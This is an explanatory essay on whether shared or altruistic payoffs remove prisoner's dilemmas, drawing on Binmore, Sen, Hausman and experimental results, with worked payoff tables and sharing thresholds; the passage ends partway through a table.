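# Do Shared Payoffs Remove Prisoner's Dilemmas or Move Them to Group Boundaries?

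## The prisoner's dilemma and what it means to share payoffs

In game theory, the prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Most discussions of it start from players who have no stake in one another's results, but many real players do have one, such as spouses, business partners, soldiers in the same unit, and software agents that a developer trains on a joint score. Some theorists hold that a large enough stake makes the dilemma disappear. Others suspect that it reappears between groups.

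The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them freedom in return for testimony against the other. If both confess, they go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences.

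The payoffs are easier to calculate with rewards instead of prison terms. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds such a version from two rules: a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff, and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
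|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters, shown here with their values in this game. A player who defects alone gets T ("temptation", 4), and a player who cooperates alone gets S ("sucker", 0). Each player gets R ("reward", 3) if both cooperate and P ("punishment", 1) if both defect. Any two-player game with these four outcomes and the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

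If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets 1 more by defecting in both cases, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do. Game theorists call an action like this dominant. Column's position is the same, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Trust therefore doesn't help, because even if Row fully believes Column's promise to cooperate, Row still gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

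Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing its own action alone. A player who leaves mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. A player who leaves mutual cooperation climbs from 3 to 4, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Dominance is the stronger property, because a dominant action is best against everything the other player might do, while an equilibrium action need only be best against the other player's equilibrium action. The difference matters when sharing payoffs has removed the dilemma but the players still have to coordinate.

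### What the numbers stand for

The 4 in the table could mean four dollars, or it could measure how much Row wants that outcome after considering everything, including what happens to Column. Whether sharing payoffs removes a prisoner's dilemma depends on which of these the table shows.

Material payoffs are quantities such as money, points, years in prison or reward from a simulated environment. Utility is a number that represents how a player ranks the outcomes, taking into account everything the player cares about. Suppose the table is in dollars and Row cares about Column's dollars as much as Row's own. Row then ranks outcomes by the total. If Column cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 to Row and defecting 4. If Column defects, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 2. Cooperation is now dominant for Row, although the dollar amounts in the table haven't changed. The two still face a prisoner's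 dilemma in dollars, but not in utilities.

The dollar version is what Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls a "game protocol". A protocol fixes who can do what and which material consequences follow, and it becomes a game only when combined with the players' preferences. In his simplified bargaining experiment, a proposer offers either an even split of some money or a 90/10 split in the proposer's favour. The responder can reject only the 90/10 split, in which case both get nothing. Early experimenters assumed that people care only about their own money, so they predicted that proposers would offer 90/10 and responders would accept. They took the contrary results as evidence against game theory. But the protocol has three possible courses of play, and each player can rank them strictly in six ways, so it is compatible with 36 different games. If the responder would rather have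 nothing than accept a tenth, and the proposer knows this, standard theory predicts the even split.

Philosophers of economics usually want the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma to be utilities. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, Hausman (2015) treats them as "total subjective comparative evaluations", rankings that take every consideration into account. He denies that choices define these rankings, because Row prefers the outcomes in which Column cooperates but never gets to choose between Column's actions. The game theorist Ken Binmore ties payoffs much more closely to choice, but agrees that they should include concern for others. On this reading, the dilemma has no special link to selfishness. Two people who want to raise money for different charities, and want none of it for themselves, can be in one.

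Experimenters mostly work with material payoffs, because those are what they can hand out. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) state in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* that their tables list money and that they make no claim about utility. This practice is reasonable, but it limits what the results can show. When people play for money, anonymously and only once, between 40 and 50 per cent typically cooperate, according to a review cited by Gold and Sugden (2007) in *Theories of Team Agency*. We can't tell from this rate alone whether those people cared about the stranger's earnings, and so were never in a prisoner's dilemma in the utility sense, or were in one and did not reason their way to the dominant action.

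The same caution applies to AI systems that receive a payoff table in a prompt. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each model against a copy of itself, and multiplied all the payoffs, which were stated as penalties, by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change any preference or best reply, so a player who cared only about the stated payoffs should have behaved the same way at every scale. The models' behaviour did change substantially, often in opposite directions. With the smallest payoffs, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Han and colleagues note that their prediction holds only if the stated payoffs are the agent's whole utility and their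 numerical form doesn't affect its choices. A model may weigh things that the table omits, or it may just handle small decimals badly, which would reveal little about what it values. Three of the five were also their makers' small models, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, it would be rash to treat the numbers in a prompt as a language model's utilities.

### Caring, contracts and training rewards

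People use "shared payoffs" for at least three arrangements, which work on different numbers.

One player may care about the other's result. This changes the utilities but not the dollars, as it did for Row above. Gold and Sugden stress that an altruist of this sort is still an ordinary individual decision-maker, because she picks what she most prefers, even though her preferences take account of other people. They contrast her with someone who asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", which changes the reasoning but need not change the payoffs. The weakness of caring as a remedy is that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt the concern, and Willis and colleagues object on this ground to solutions that build concern for others into an agent.

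A contract changes the material payoffs themselves, and it works on players who care only about themselves. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives an example in which two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the lone cooperator loses 3. The players then sign an agreement under which a defector pays a cooperator 1.5, so a lone defector and a lone cooperator each lose 1.5. Cooperation is now dominant, because a player loses 1 rather than 1.5 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 2 by cooperating with a defector. Both players also have a selfish reason to sign, since they expect to lose 2 without the contract and 1 with it. In the running table, a payment of 2 from defector to cooperator also makes cooperation dominant, because a player then gets 3 rather than 2 by cooperating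 with a cooperator, and 2 rather than 1 by cooperating with a defector.

Willis and colleagues prefer a contract in which each player commits in advance to hand over a fixed fraction of its earnings, regardless of the actions anyone takes. In their illustration, villagers who overuse a forest agree to give part of the wood they cut to the other villagers. Each then gains less from felling an extra tree and has a stake in the forest's health, because the others will share the wood they cut later. Both sorts of contract need enforcement, whether by a court, reputation or code that executes the transfer. The commitment is necessary because, as Christoffersen and colleagues note, merely letting agents make gifts to each other during play cannot change a game's Nash equilibria.

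The remaining arrangement belongs to machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward that strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. The developer is free to compute that reward from several agents' results. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives the formula for n agents, where *Rᵢ* is agent *i*'s own reward and *s* is the fraction it retains:

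*Rᵢ′ = s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards)*

At *s* = 1 nobody shares. At *s* = 1/*n* each agent's own reward counts as much as every other agent's, so all agents receive the group's average, a team reward. For two agents in the running table, each receives 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one defects and 1 if both defect, so cooperation is dominant.

The same formula applies to a contract, but a contract changes what the players receive, so a lone defector ends up with less than 4. When agents are trained on a team reward, the environment may still record 4 for one agent and 0 for the other, even though the learning algorithm used 2 for both. Unlike parties to a contract, the agents haven't agreed to anything, and researchers have to observe a trained agent to find out whether it acts as if it wanted the quantity in the formula.

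### Why identical payoffs rule the dilemma out

When sharing is complete, every player has the same payoff in every outcome. Game theorists call this a common-interest game. No such game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the proof takes two lines:

1. When one player defects alone, that player gets T and the other gets S, so identical payoffs require T = S.
2. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > S.

Two players who rank the outcomes identically can't be in a prisoner's dilemma, because in that game Row ranks "Row defects alone" as the best of the four outcomes and Column ranks it as the worst. This argument uses only each player's own ranking, so it doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, which many economists refuse to do.

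The result also extends to larger teams. Suppose everyone cooperates at first, and the players then switch to defection one at a time. If defecting is always the better choice, each switch raises the switching player's payoff, and since all payoffs are identical, it raises everybody's. Once all the players have switched, everyone is better off than under mutual cooperation. This contradicts the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual defection leaves everyone worse off.

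The proof covers only complete sharing; how much partial sharing would remove the dilemma depends on the sizes of the payoffs. The proof also does not guarantee that a team with identical payoffs will do well. Gold and Sugden discuss a common-interest game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each say "high" or "low". Both get a large prize if both say "high", a small prize if both say "low" and nothing if they differ. Nearly everyone says "high". Yet "low" is the best reply to a partner who says "low", so both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, and the standard assumption that each player maximizes its own expected payoff does not determine which one they will pick.

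Willis and colleagues construct a harder case, a three-player game about paying taxes in which the total payoff is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If the three pool their payoffs completely, they all want exactly one defector, but none of them knows who it should be. They can still end up with a poor result even though their interests no longer conflict.

### Removed, weakened or moved

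Because of cases like these, "removed" needs a definition. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only when an outcome with the highest total has become dominant, so that rational players reach it whatever they believe about each other. Other researchers require only that such an outcome be a Nash equilibrium. The tax game meets only this looser standard. The running table with a team reward meets both, since cooperation is dominant there. Under either standard, one also has to specify whether it applies to utilities or dollars, because Row's concern for Column removed the dilemma from the utilities but not from the dollars.

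A dilemma is weakened when the order T > R > P > S survives but players gain less by defecting. Suppose each player values the other's dollars at a tenth of its own. The payoffs become 4, 3.3, 1.1 and 0.4. Defecting now gains a player 0.7 instead of 1, and mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by 2.2 instead of 2. Players who always take the dominant action will still defect, but people don't always do so. Across three experiments with 1,993 participants, Gächter and colleagues varied the money at stake and found that cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. A larger temptation to defect against a cooperator clearly reduced cooperation only when participants saw several games with different payoffs. Partial sharing could therefore plausibly make people more cooperative even where the dilemma remains.

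For a dilemma to move to a group boundary, sharing has to end the conflict inside each group but leave one between the groups. Let Row and Column in the running table be two companies that each divide their earnings equally among their partners. Partners in the same company have identical payoffs, so by the proof above no prisoner's dilemma can arise among them. They all want to maximize their company's total, which is 1 higher if the company defects, whatever the other company does. The partners in both companies therefore vote unanimously to defect, and each company earns 1 instead of the 3 it would have earned if both had cooperated.

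## Is it still a prisoner's dilemma if the players care about each other?

Many game theorists answer no, provided that the players care enough. Their argument has three premises:

1. The payoffs in a game represent everything that matters to a player's choice, including any concern for the other player.
2. What makes a game a prisoner's dilemma is the order of those payoffs, T > R > P > S.
3. Enough concern for the other player changes that order.

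If this is true, people who cooperate because they care about each other were never in a prisoner's dilemma, even if their dollar payoffs were ranked as in one.

Ken Binmore has defended this argument for decades. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, reviews Binmore's statements of it, starting with his distinction between modelling a game and analysing it. Modelling means writing down what the players can do, what they know and how they rank the results, and analysing means working out what rational players will then do. On Binmore's view, every motive has to go in at the modelling stage. Suppose someone looks at a finished table with T > R > P > S and says that the players might cooperate because they feel sorry for each other. Binmore's objection is that this adds the motive too late, because if the players do feel sorry for each other,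 the table was wrong from the start.

Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, also rejects the argument for cooperation based on the question "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" Row's choice has no effect on Column's, so Row has no reason to consider what would happen if both did the same. For Binmore, then, opponents who appeal to sympathy are discussing the wrong game, while those who accept the payoffs and still recommend cooperation are analysing the right game wrongly. He calls the correct analysis trivial and wonders why it has attracted such an enormous literature.

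### Do choices define payoffs?

Binmore reads the first premise in a particularly strong way, taking payoffs to be "revealed preferences". The economist Paul Samuelson started the theory of revealed preference in the 1930s to describe what consumers buy without mentioning anything unobservable in their heads. In this theory, someone who takes B when A was available counts as preferring B to A.

To fill in a payoff table this way, we ask what Row would do if Row knew that Column had cooperated. If Row would defect, we write a larger number for defecting alone than for mutual cooperation. We then ask what Row would do if Row knew that Column had defected, and fill in the other two numbers the same way. The numbers record only what Row would choose, without explaining why. It then seems to follow by definition that Row defects in a prisoner's dilemma, and that anyone who cooperates was playing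 a different game.

Lehtinen agrees that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but thinks revealed preference can't be the reason. One difficulty is that people's choices in a game show too little about how they rank its outcomes. He borrows an example from Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. If he doesn't, each gets 2. If he proposes and she accepts, he gets 3 and she gets 1, and if she refuses, he gets 1 and she gets 3. Elizabeth would refuse, so if Darcy foresees this, he doesn't propose. He would do the same if he had no wish to marry her, so an observer couldn't tell the two cases apart. Giving Darcy further choices wouldn't help, because he can't choose whether Elizabeth accepts. Hausman makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, where Row never gets to choose between Column's actions.

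Binmore can answer that he means hypothetical choices, the ones Row would make if someone offered the outcomes directly. Lehtinen accepts payoffs of this kind. But nobody can observe a hypothetical choice, so the theory loses the advantage that made it attractive. Also, Row doesn't know in the real game what Column has done, so we need a principle of rational choice to get from "Row would defect if told what Column did" to "Row will defect without being told".

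The rule in standard theory is to maximize expected payoff. Row gets 1 more by defecting whether Column cooperates or defects, so defecting is the better choice however likely Row thinks Column is to cooperate. This argument works equally well if preferences are, as Hausman thinks, states of mind that combine with beliefs to explain what people do. In an earlier article, *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman recommends that economists abandon the notion of revealed preference.

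So the payoff argument still works without revealed preference, but its conclusion is narrower. Lehtinen points out that a person can cooperate in a real prisoner's dilemma by not choosing the dominant strategy. Standard theory would call this irrational, but it isn't a contradiction. Row's cooperation is therefore evidence of a different game only if it came from how Row ranked the outcomes, rather than from confusion or habit.

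### Sen on commitment

The economist Amartya Sen had a more basic objection to the idea that people do what they most prefer. In the 1970s he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If another person's suffering upsets me and I help, I act from sympathy, and I feel better when the suffering stops. If I help because I think it's right, even though I know I would be better off doing something else, I act from commitment. Sen argued that commitment can lead people to choose against their own preference ranking.

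Suppose Row has promised Column to cooperate. Row still prefers 4 to 3 and 1 to 0, but keeps the promise. If these numbers are Row's payoffs, Row has cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma because of the promise.

Binmore replies that the promise belongs in the payoffs. Getting 4 honestly and getting 4 by breaking a promise are different outcomes, and Row may rank them differently, which is consistent with game theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists guilt alongside money as a possible consequence of a game. If breaking the promise is as bad for Row as losing 2, defecting is worth 2 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and −1 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperation is then dominant, and on this description Row does not act against any preference by cooperating.

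Sen and Binmore had a similar dispute about apples. In Sen's example, a polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing when only one is left. If the options are "apple" and "no apple", her choices look inconsistent. Binmore says we have described the options badly, because taking the last apple is a breach of etiquette and taking one of two is not. Lehtinen doesn't dispute the new description, but he asks how we arrived at it. We already knew about etiquette, but someone with only the record of the guest's choices could not have told whether she was polite, inconsistent or no longer hungry.

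This is a good objection to deriving payoffs from choices alone, but not to the weaker claim that payoffs should include commitments once we know about them, however we learned of them. The remaining disagreement between Sen and Binmore seems to me to be largely about what "payoff" means. People can clearly act against their payoffs if payoffs measure how well off they are. But if payoffs measure how a person ranks outcomes after considering everything, which is how Hausman uses them, the ranking already reflects Row's promise.

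With the broader meaning, however, a player with a higher payoff isn't necessarily better off, since the payoff may reflect a duty. Saying that mutual defection is worse for both then means only that both would prefer mutual cooperation. The payoffs also can't easily capture differences in how people reason, such as whether they ask Gold and Sugden's question of what "we" should do, because these differences need not change how anyone ranks the outcomes.

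### What kind of concern, and whose

The second premise, that only the order of the payoffs matters, has strong support among theorists. In Hausman's version of the game, replacing one of the 4s with 12, the other with 12,468 and both 1s with −36 would leave the game unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same definition for the simplest case, but notes that some writers also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Without this condition, players could do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

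Many experimenters instead call a game a prisoner's dilemma if its money payoffs have that structure. Schmidt-Petri's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review of a 2015 essay collection, contrasts two chapters on this point. Charles Holt, Cathleen Johnson and David Schmidtz treat any game that looks like a prisoner's dilemma as one. They observe that people often cooperate in such games and conclude that players don't behave as standard game theory predicts. Hausman says that a player who cares about the other's earnings may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the experimenter thinks otherwise.

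Either usage is fine if applied consistently. But the name alone doesn't support the conclusion Holt and his co-authors draw. In Weibull's terms, a table of dollar payoffs is only a protocol, and we can't predict what the players will do from it without adding their preferences.

The third premise is true in that some kinds of concern change the order. The table below gives Row's payoffs in the running game under four attitudes.

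| Row's attitude | T | R | P | S | Row's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about own dollars | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Always defect |
| Counts Column's dollars half as much as own | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Always cooperate |
| Loses 2 by breaking a promise to cooperate | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Always cooperate |
| Loses 2 by exploiting a cooperator | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Do what Column does |

The change from the first line to any of the others is a payoff transformation. The dollars stay the same and Row still decides alone; only Row's ranking of the outcomes changes. How much Row must care about the other player for the ranking to change depends on the size of the payoffs.

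In the last line Row feels guilty about exploiting a cooperator but doesn't mind defecting against a defector. This gives the order R > T > P > S, which game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, and mutual defection still is. Let *p* be the probability Row assigns to Column cooperating. Row expects 3*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from defecting, so Row should cooperate if *p* is more than one half. Row's best choice now depends on how much Row trusts Column, which it didn't in the original game. Two people with this attitude are not in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may both defect because each is afraid that the other will.

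It also matters whether both players care. Suppose Row is the guilty player of the last line and Column cares only about Column's own dollars. Column defects whatever Row does. If Row knows this, Row defects too, because 1 is better than 0. Both end up with 1, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. This is the same result as in the ordinary dilemma, even though Row is no longer tempted to exploit Column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests calling this game a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, since defecting makes sense for Row only if Row knows how Column ranks the outcomes.

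If Row instead values each of Column's dollars half as much as one of Row's own, Row cooperates anyway and Column gets $4. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma under any of these definitions. But Row ends up with no money, and we can't determine whether Row should be content with that just from how the game is classified.

### Can the account be tested?

The most common complaint about the payoff account is that it can't be wrong. If people defect, they were in a prisoner's dilemma and behaved rationally, and if they cooperate, they must have been in some other game. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, make a related complaint about utility theory in general. They say it defines utility so thinly that almost any behaviour could count as maximizing it, so the theory's fit with so many cases means little.

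Binmore has himself made this complaint about backward induction, the principle that players should work out what will happen at the last move of a game and reason back to the first. Lehtinen quotes him as saying that a strict revealed-preference approach would make backward induction a tautology, because we could fill in the payoffs after seeing what people did. Lehtinen asks why the approach is then acceptable for dominance. I can't find a good answer in the passages he quotes, and choosing the payoffs afterwards would let us protect either principle from any evidence.

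A defender of the payoff account does better to separate two claims. "Rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma" follows from definitions and a principle of choice, so it doesn't need an experimental test. "These people, offered these sums of money, are in a prisoner's dilemma" is a claim about how they rank the outcomes, and it can be false. When people cooperate in an experiment where the theory predicted defection, Lehtinen says, at least one of three things must be wrong: the payoffs in the model, the principle of choice, or the assumption that the players are rational. We can't tell which from the experiment alone, so we need independent evidence about at least one of them.

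One way to get such evidence is to measure preferences separately from play. An experimenter could ask Row to choose between 3 dollars each and 4 dollars for Row with nothing for Column, and then between 1 dollar each and nothing for Row with 4 dollars for Column. Column would have no say in either choice. If Row takes the 4 dollars in the first case and 1 dollar each in the second, Row seems to rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. If Row then cooperates in the actual game, a defender of the payoff account can no longer simply say that Row cared about Column's earnings.

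The defender could still reply that Row may not mind giving Column 4 dollars as a gift and yet hate losing them to a Column who defected. Lehtinen argues that this is a general problem for measuring preferences outside a game, because people may care how a result came about as well as who gets what. The experimenter could reduce the problem by telling Row what Column actually did and then letting Row choose, which would turn Binmore's hypothetical questions into real choices. Even then, Row might behave differently when uncertain about Column. So the measurements depend on some assumptions about psychology, as do measurements of most things about people. This is a problem only for a theorist who insists on making no such assumptions. Hausman concludes in his 2000 article that economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to think that this meant avoiding all talk of states of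 mind.

The other way to test the account is to see whether the payoffs we infer from one game predict behaviour in another. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) grants that a theorist with enough parameters can fit a utility function to any behaviour, but he insists that this is empty unless the function predicts what people will do in at least some new situations. His main target is Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's theory, in which people dislike unequal results. Fehr and Schmidt claimed to have estimated this dislike from ultimatum games, which are bargaining experiments much like Weibull's, and then to have predicted behaviour in other games. Binmore objects, following Avner Shaked, that the ultimatum data fixed only a range for the estimates, so Fehr and Schmidt must have used further information to choose values within it. The test is fair, but Binmore was a party to this dispute,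 so his verdict that no such prediction had succeeded is not neutral.

Binmore accepts that concern for others belongs in the payoffs, but his position makes it harder to use that concern to explain cooperation in laboratories. He thinks most people care only a little about strangers, yet inexperienced players often cooperate. Two surveys of public-goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, found that roughly 90 per cent of players end up paying nothing. Binmore asks why the early cooperation would disappear with practice if large and stable concern for others had produced it.

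Binmore suspects that inexperienced players follow habits from ordinary life, where they meet the same people again and can punish those who cheat. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described a public-goods game to her research assistants among the Orma, an East African people, they recognized it as *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for projects such as a school. The Orma gave generously in the experiment even though nobody enforced contributions, as villagers do in a real harambee. Binmore concludes that it isn't useful to model inexperienced players as maximizing anything. If he is right, these players have no utilities to put in a payoff table, and whether they were "really" in a prisoner's dilemma has no clear answer.

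I don't think the fall in contributions settles the matter in his favour. A player with the guilty attitude in the table above would also start by cooperating and stop after meeting enough defectors, because their estimate of *p* would change even though their preferences hadn't. To distinguish this from a fading habit, we would need to know what the players expected of each other, which their total contributions don't show.

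### An opponent whose aims we don't share

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI, built an example to show that decent people can be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if ordinary decency can change the payoffs. He complains that the usual story about prisoners doesn't give readers the intended payoffs. In his version of that story, each prisoner faces one year in prison, and testifying takes a year off the prisoner's own sentence but adds two years to the accomplice's. Readers are told to imagine that they don't care about the accomplice, but Yudkowsky thinks most of them can't. They feel that both prisoners should stay silent because, given what readers actually care about, silence may well be the better choice.

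So he replaces the accomplice with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary intelligence that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure, and the paperclip maximizer can use the same substance to make paperclips. Each side can cooperate in producing the substance or try to seize more of it, which destroys some. The two have never met before and will never meet again.

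| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | No lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Hardly anyone would give up a billion lives so that an alien machine can have two more paperclips. Yudkowsky also stipulates that the maximizer feels no pleasure, pain or betrayal, so we have no reason to feel sorry for it. Our ranking is therefore T > R > P > S even after we count everything we care about. The maximizer has the same ranking, so both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Readers who were sure that cooperating is rational now have to defend it in a case where they want to defect.

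The example shows that some games keep the order T > R > P > S even when the payoffs include everything the players care about, so the payoff account doesn't rule out prisoner's dilemmas by definition. The example doesn't prove that defecting is right, and Yudkowsky leaves that question to the reader.

It also shows that caring about others is not enough to escape the dilemma. The humans here want to defect because they care about the sick, and a billion lives are at stake. Concern removes a dilemma between two players only if it extends to what the other player wants. If players care only about people on their own side, that concern can be their reason to defect.

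Paperclip maximizers are an extreme case, and people feel at least a little sympathy for most human opponents. Binmore thinks we inherited this sympathy from ancestors who lived in small bands of relatives. Biologists expect animals to make sacrifices for their kin, and nearly everyone in such a band was kin, so a general willingness to help would have mostly helped relatives. That would explain why people make small sacrifices for strangers but few regularly make large ones, though Binmore offers this as an evolutionary explanation, not a measurement.

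On the payoff account, whether a game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how its players rank the outcomes. If two players each count the other's result heavily enough, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and it would be a mistake to cite their cooperation as evidence that rational people cooperate in one. We need separate evidence to know whether the members of a real family, company or army unit count each other's results that heavily, and whether they count the results of anyone outside it.

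## How much sharing removes the dilemma

Suppose each player maximizes its own material payoff plus α times the other player's. The sharing weight α is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a player who values the other's dollars as much as its own. Cooperation is dominant for Row if Row does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, whether Column cooperates or defects.

If Column cooperates, cooperating gives both players R, which is worth R + αR to Row. Defecting gives Row T and Column S, which is worth T + αS. Row does at least as well by cooperating if R + αR ≥ T + αS, which rearranges to

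α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

If Column defects, cooperating is worth S + αT to Row and defecting is worth P + αP. Row does at least as well by cooperating if S + αT ≥ P + αP, or

α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

Each fraction is Row's gain from defecting divided by Column's loss. In the running table, Row gains 1 and Column loses 3 in both cases, so both thresholds equal 1/3. A player who values the other's dollar more than a third as much as its own should cooperate whatever the other does, and a player at exactly 1/3 is indifferent.

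The thresholds depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between the payoffs. Doubling every payoff or adding $10 to each leaves both thresholds unchanged, but other changes can shift them a lot while preserving the order T > R > P > S. Someone who knows only that a game is a prisoner's dilemma therefore knows very little about how much sharing would remove it.

### Chicken: caring enough for one case only

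Another common set of payoffs is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up $2 and the other player gets $3 more, so the first threshold is 2/3. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up $1 and the other player gets $4 more, so the second is 1/4. A player with α = 1/2 is above the second threshold but below the first, and so will cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator. This happens because cooperating with a defector helps the other player more and requires giving up less.

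With α = 1/2 for both players, the dollars turn into these utilities:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Mutual defection is now the worst outcome for both players, and the payoff order is T > R > S > P. Game theorists call this game Chicken. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) traces the name to Bertrand Russell's description of two motorists who speed toward each other, with the one who swerves called "chicken". Each driver wants to swerve only if the other keeps going.

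In two equilibria, one player yields and the other doesn't, and nothing in the table indicates which player should yield. In a third, each player chooses at random, cooperating with probability 2/3, so both defect one time in nine. According to *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015), about half of the choices in single-round Chicken experiments are cooperative, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

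Two players with α = 1/2 are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may not be much better off. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Column gets $5 and Row gets nothing, which is less in total than the $6 they would get if both cooperated. They may also both defect, each hoping that the other will cooperate. Cooperation becomes dominant only when α reaches the higher of the two thresholds, 2/3.

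### When full sharing is not enough

The thresholds can also come in the opposite order. Let T = 8, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 0. Defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by 2 and lowers the other player's by 6, so the first threshold is 1/3. Defecting against a defector raises the player's own payoff by 5 and lowers the other player's by 3, so the second is 5/3. Between these values the players are in an assurance game, like the guilty players in the previous section, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. Since 5/3 is greater than 1, they are still in an assurance game under full sharing.

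We can check this by letting the players pool their money and divide it equally. Each then gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if both defect and 4 if only one cooperates. They agree about which outcomes are better, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. But a player who expects the other to defect should also defect, because cooperating alone would cut their total from 10 to 8. Cooperating is better if the other player is more than 1/3 likely to cooperate.

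Setting α = 1 in the two conditions shows that full sharing makes cooperation dominant if T + S is at least 2P and at most 2R, meaning the total payoff with one defector lies between the totals for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If that total is lower than both, the players have the problem just described. If it is higher than both, they do best when exactly one of them defects, and they have to settle which one.

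More sharing can't help once the players agree on the value of every outcome. Colman and colleagues show this with a game in which both players get 9 if they cooperate and 7 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If each player instead maximizes the sum, mutual cooperation is worth 18, mutual defection 14 and the other outcomes 8. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria in both cases. They therefore turn to team reasoning, which changes how the players reason about the payoffs.

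Full sharing can even create a coordination problem that selfish players would not have had. Tilley (1999) gives an example in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*. Two players each choose A or B and get $9 each if they choose the same letter. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both choose A, which earns $9 rather than nothing if the other player chooses A, and $10 rather than $9 if the other chooses B. Players who weigh both incomes equally care only about the average, which is $9 if they match on either letter and $5 if they don't. Neither has a reason to prefer A, so they may fail to match.

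A short conversation would not solve the original prisoner's dilemma, but it would solve either of these coordination problems, because neither player has any motive to mislead the other or break an agreement.

### Too much altruism

Suppose two players, Row and Column, can each either "give", which adds $1 to the other's money, or "keep", which adds $3 to their own. Selfish players both keep and end with $3 each. Now suppose that each player cares only about the other's money. Row gives, because giving adds $1 to Column's money and keeping adds nothing. Column does the same, and they end with $1 each. Each would have preferred that both keep, because the other would then have had $3.

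This is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping counts as cooperation. Row most wants Column alone to keep, because Column then gets $4. Column gets $3 when both keep, $1 when both give, and nothing when only Row keeps. These are the numbers in the running table. Colman and colleagues prove that pure altruists in any two-player game have the same equilibria as selfish players who have swapped payoff functions. Swapping the payoffs in any prisoner's dilemma for selfish players therefore produces a prisoner's dilemma for pure altruists.

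Pure altruism is rare, and in this game the dilemma appears only when α is above 3. But Tilley shows that players who care only slightly more about each other's money than their own can also face a dilemma. His example uses the same labels, and both players get $20 if both keep and $19 if both give. If only one keeps, that player gets $40 and the other gets nothing. Each player weights its own money at 0.45 and the other's at 0.55.

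| | Dollars for Row, Column | Worth to Row |
|---|---|---|
| Row gives, Column keeps | 0, 40 | 22 |
| Both keep | 20, 20 | 20 |
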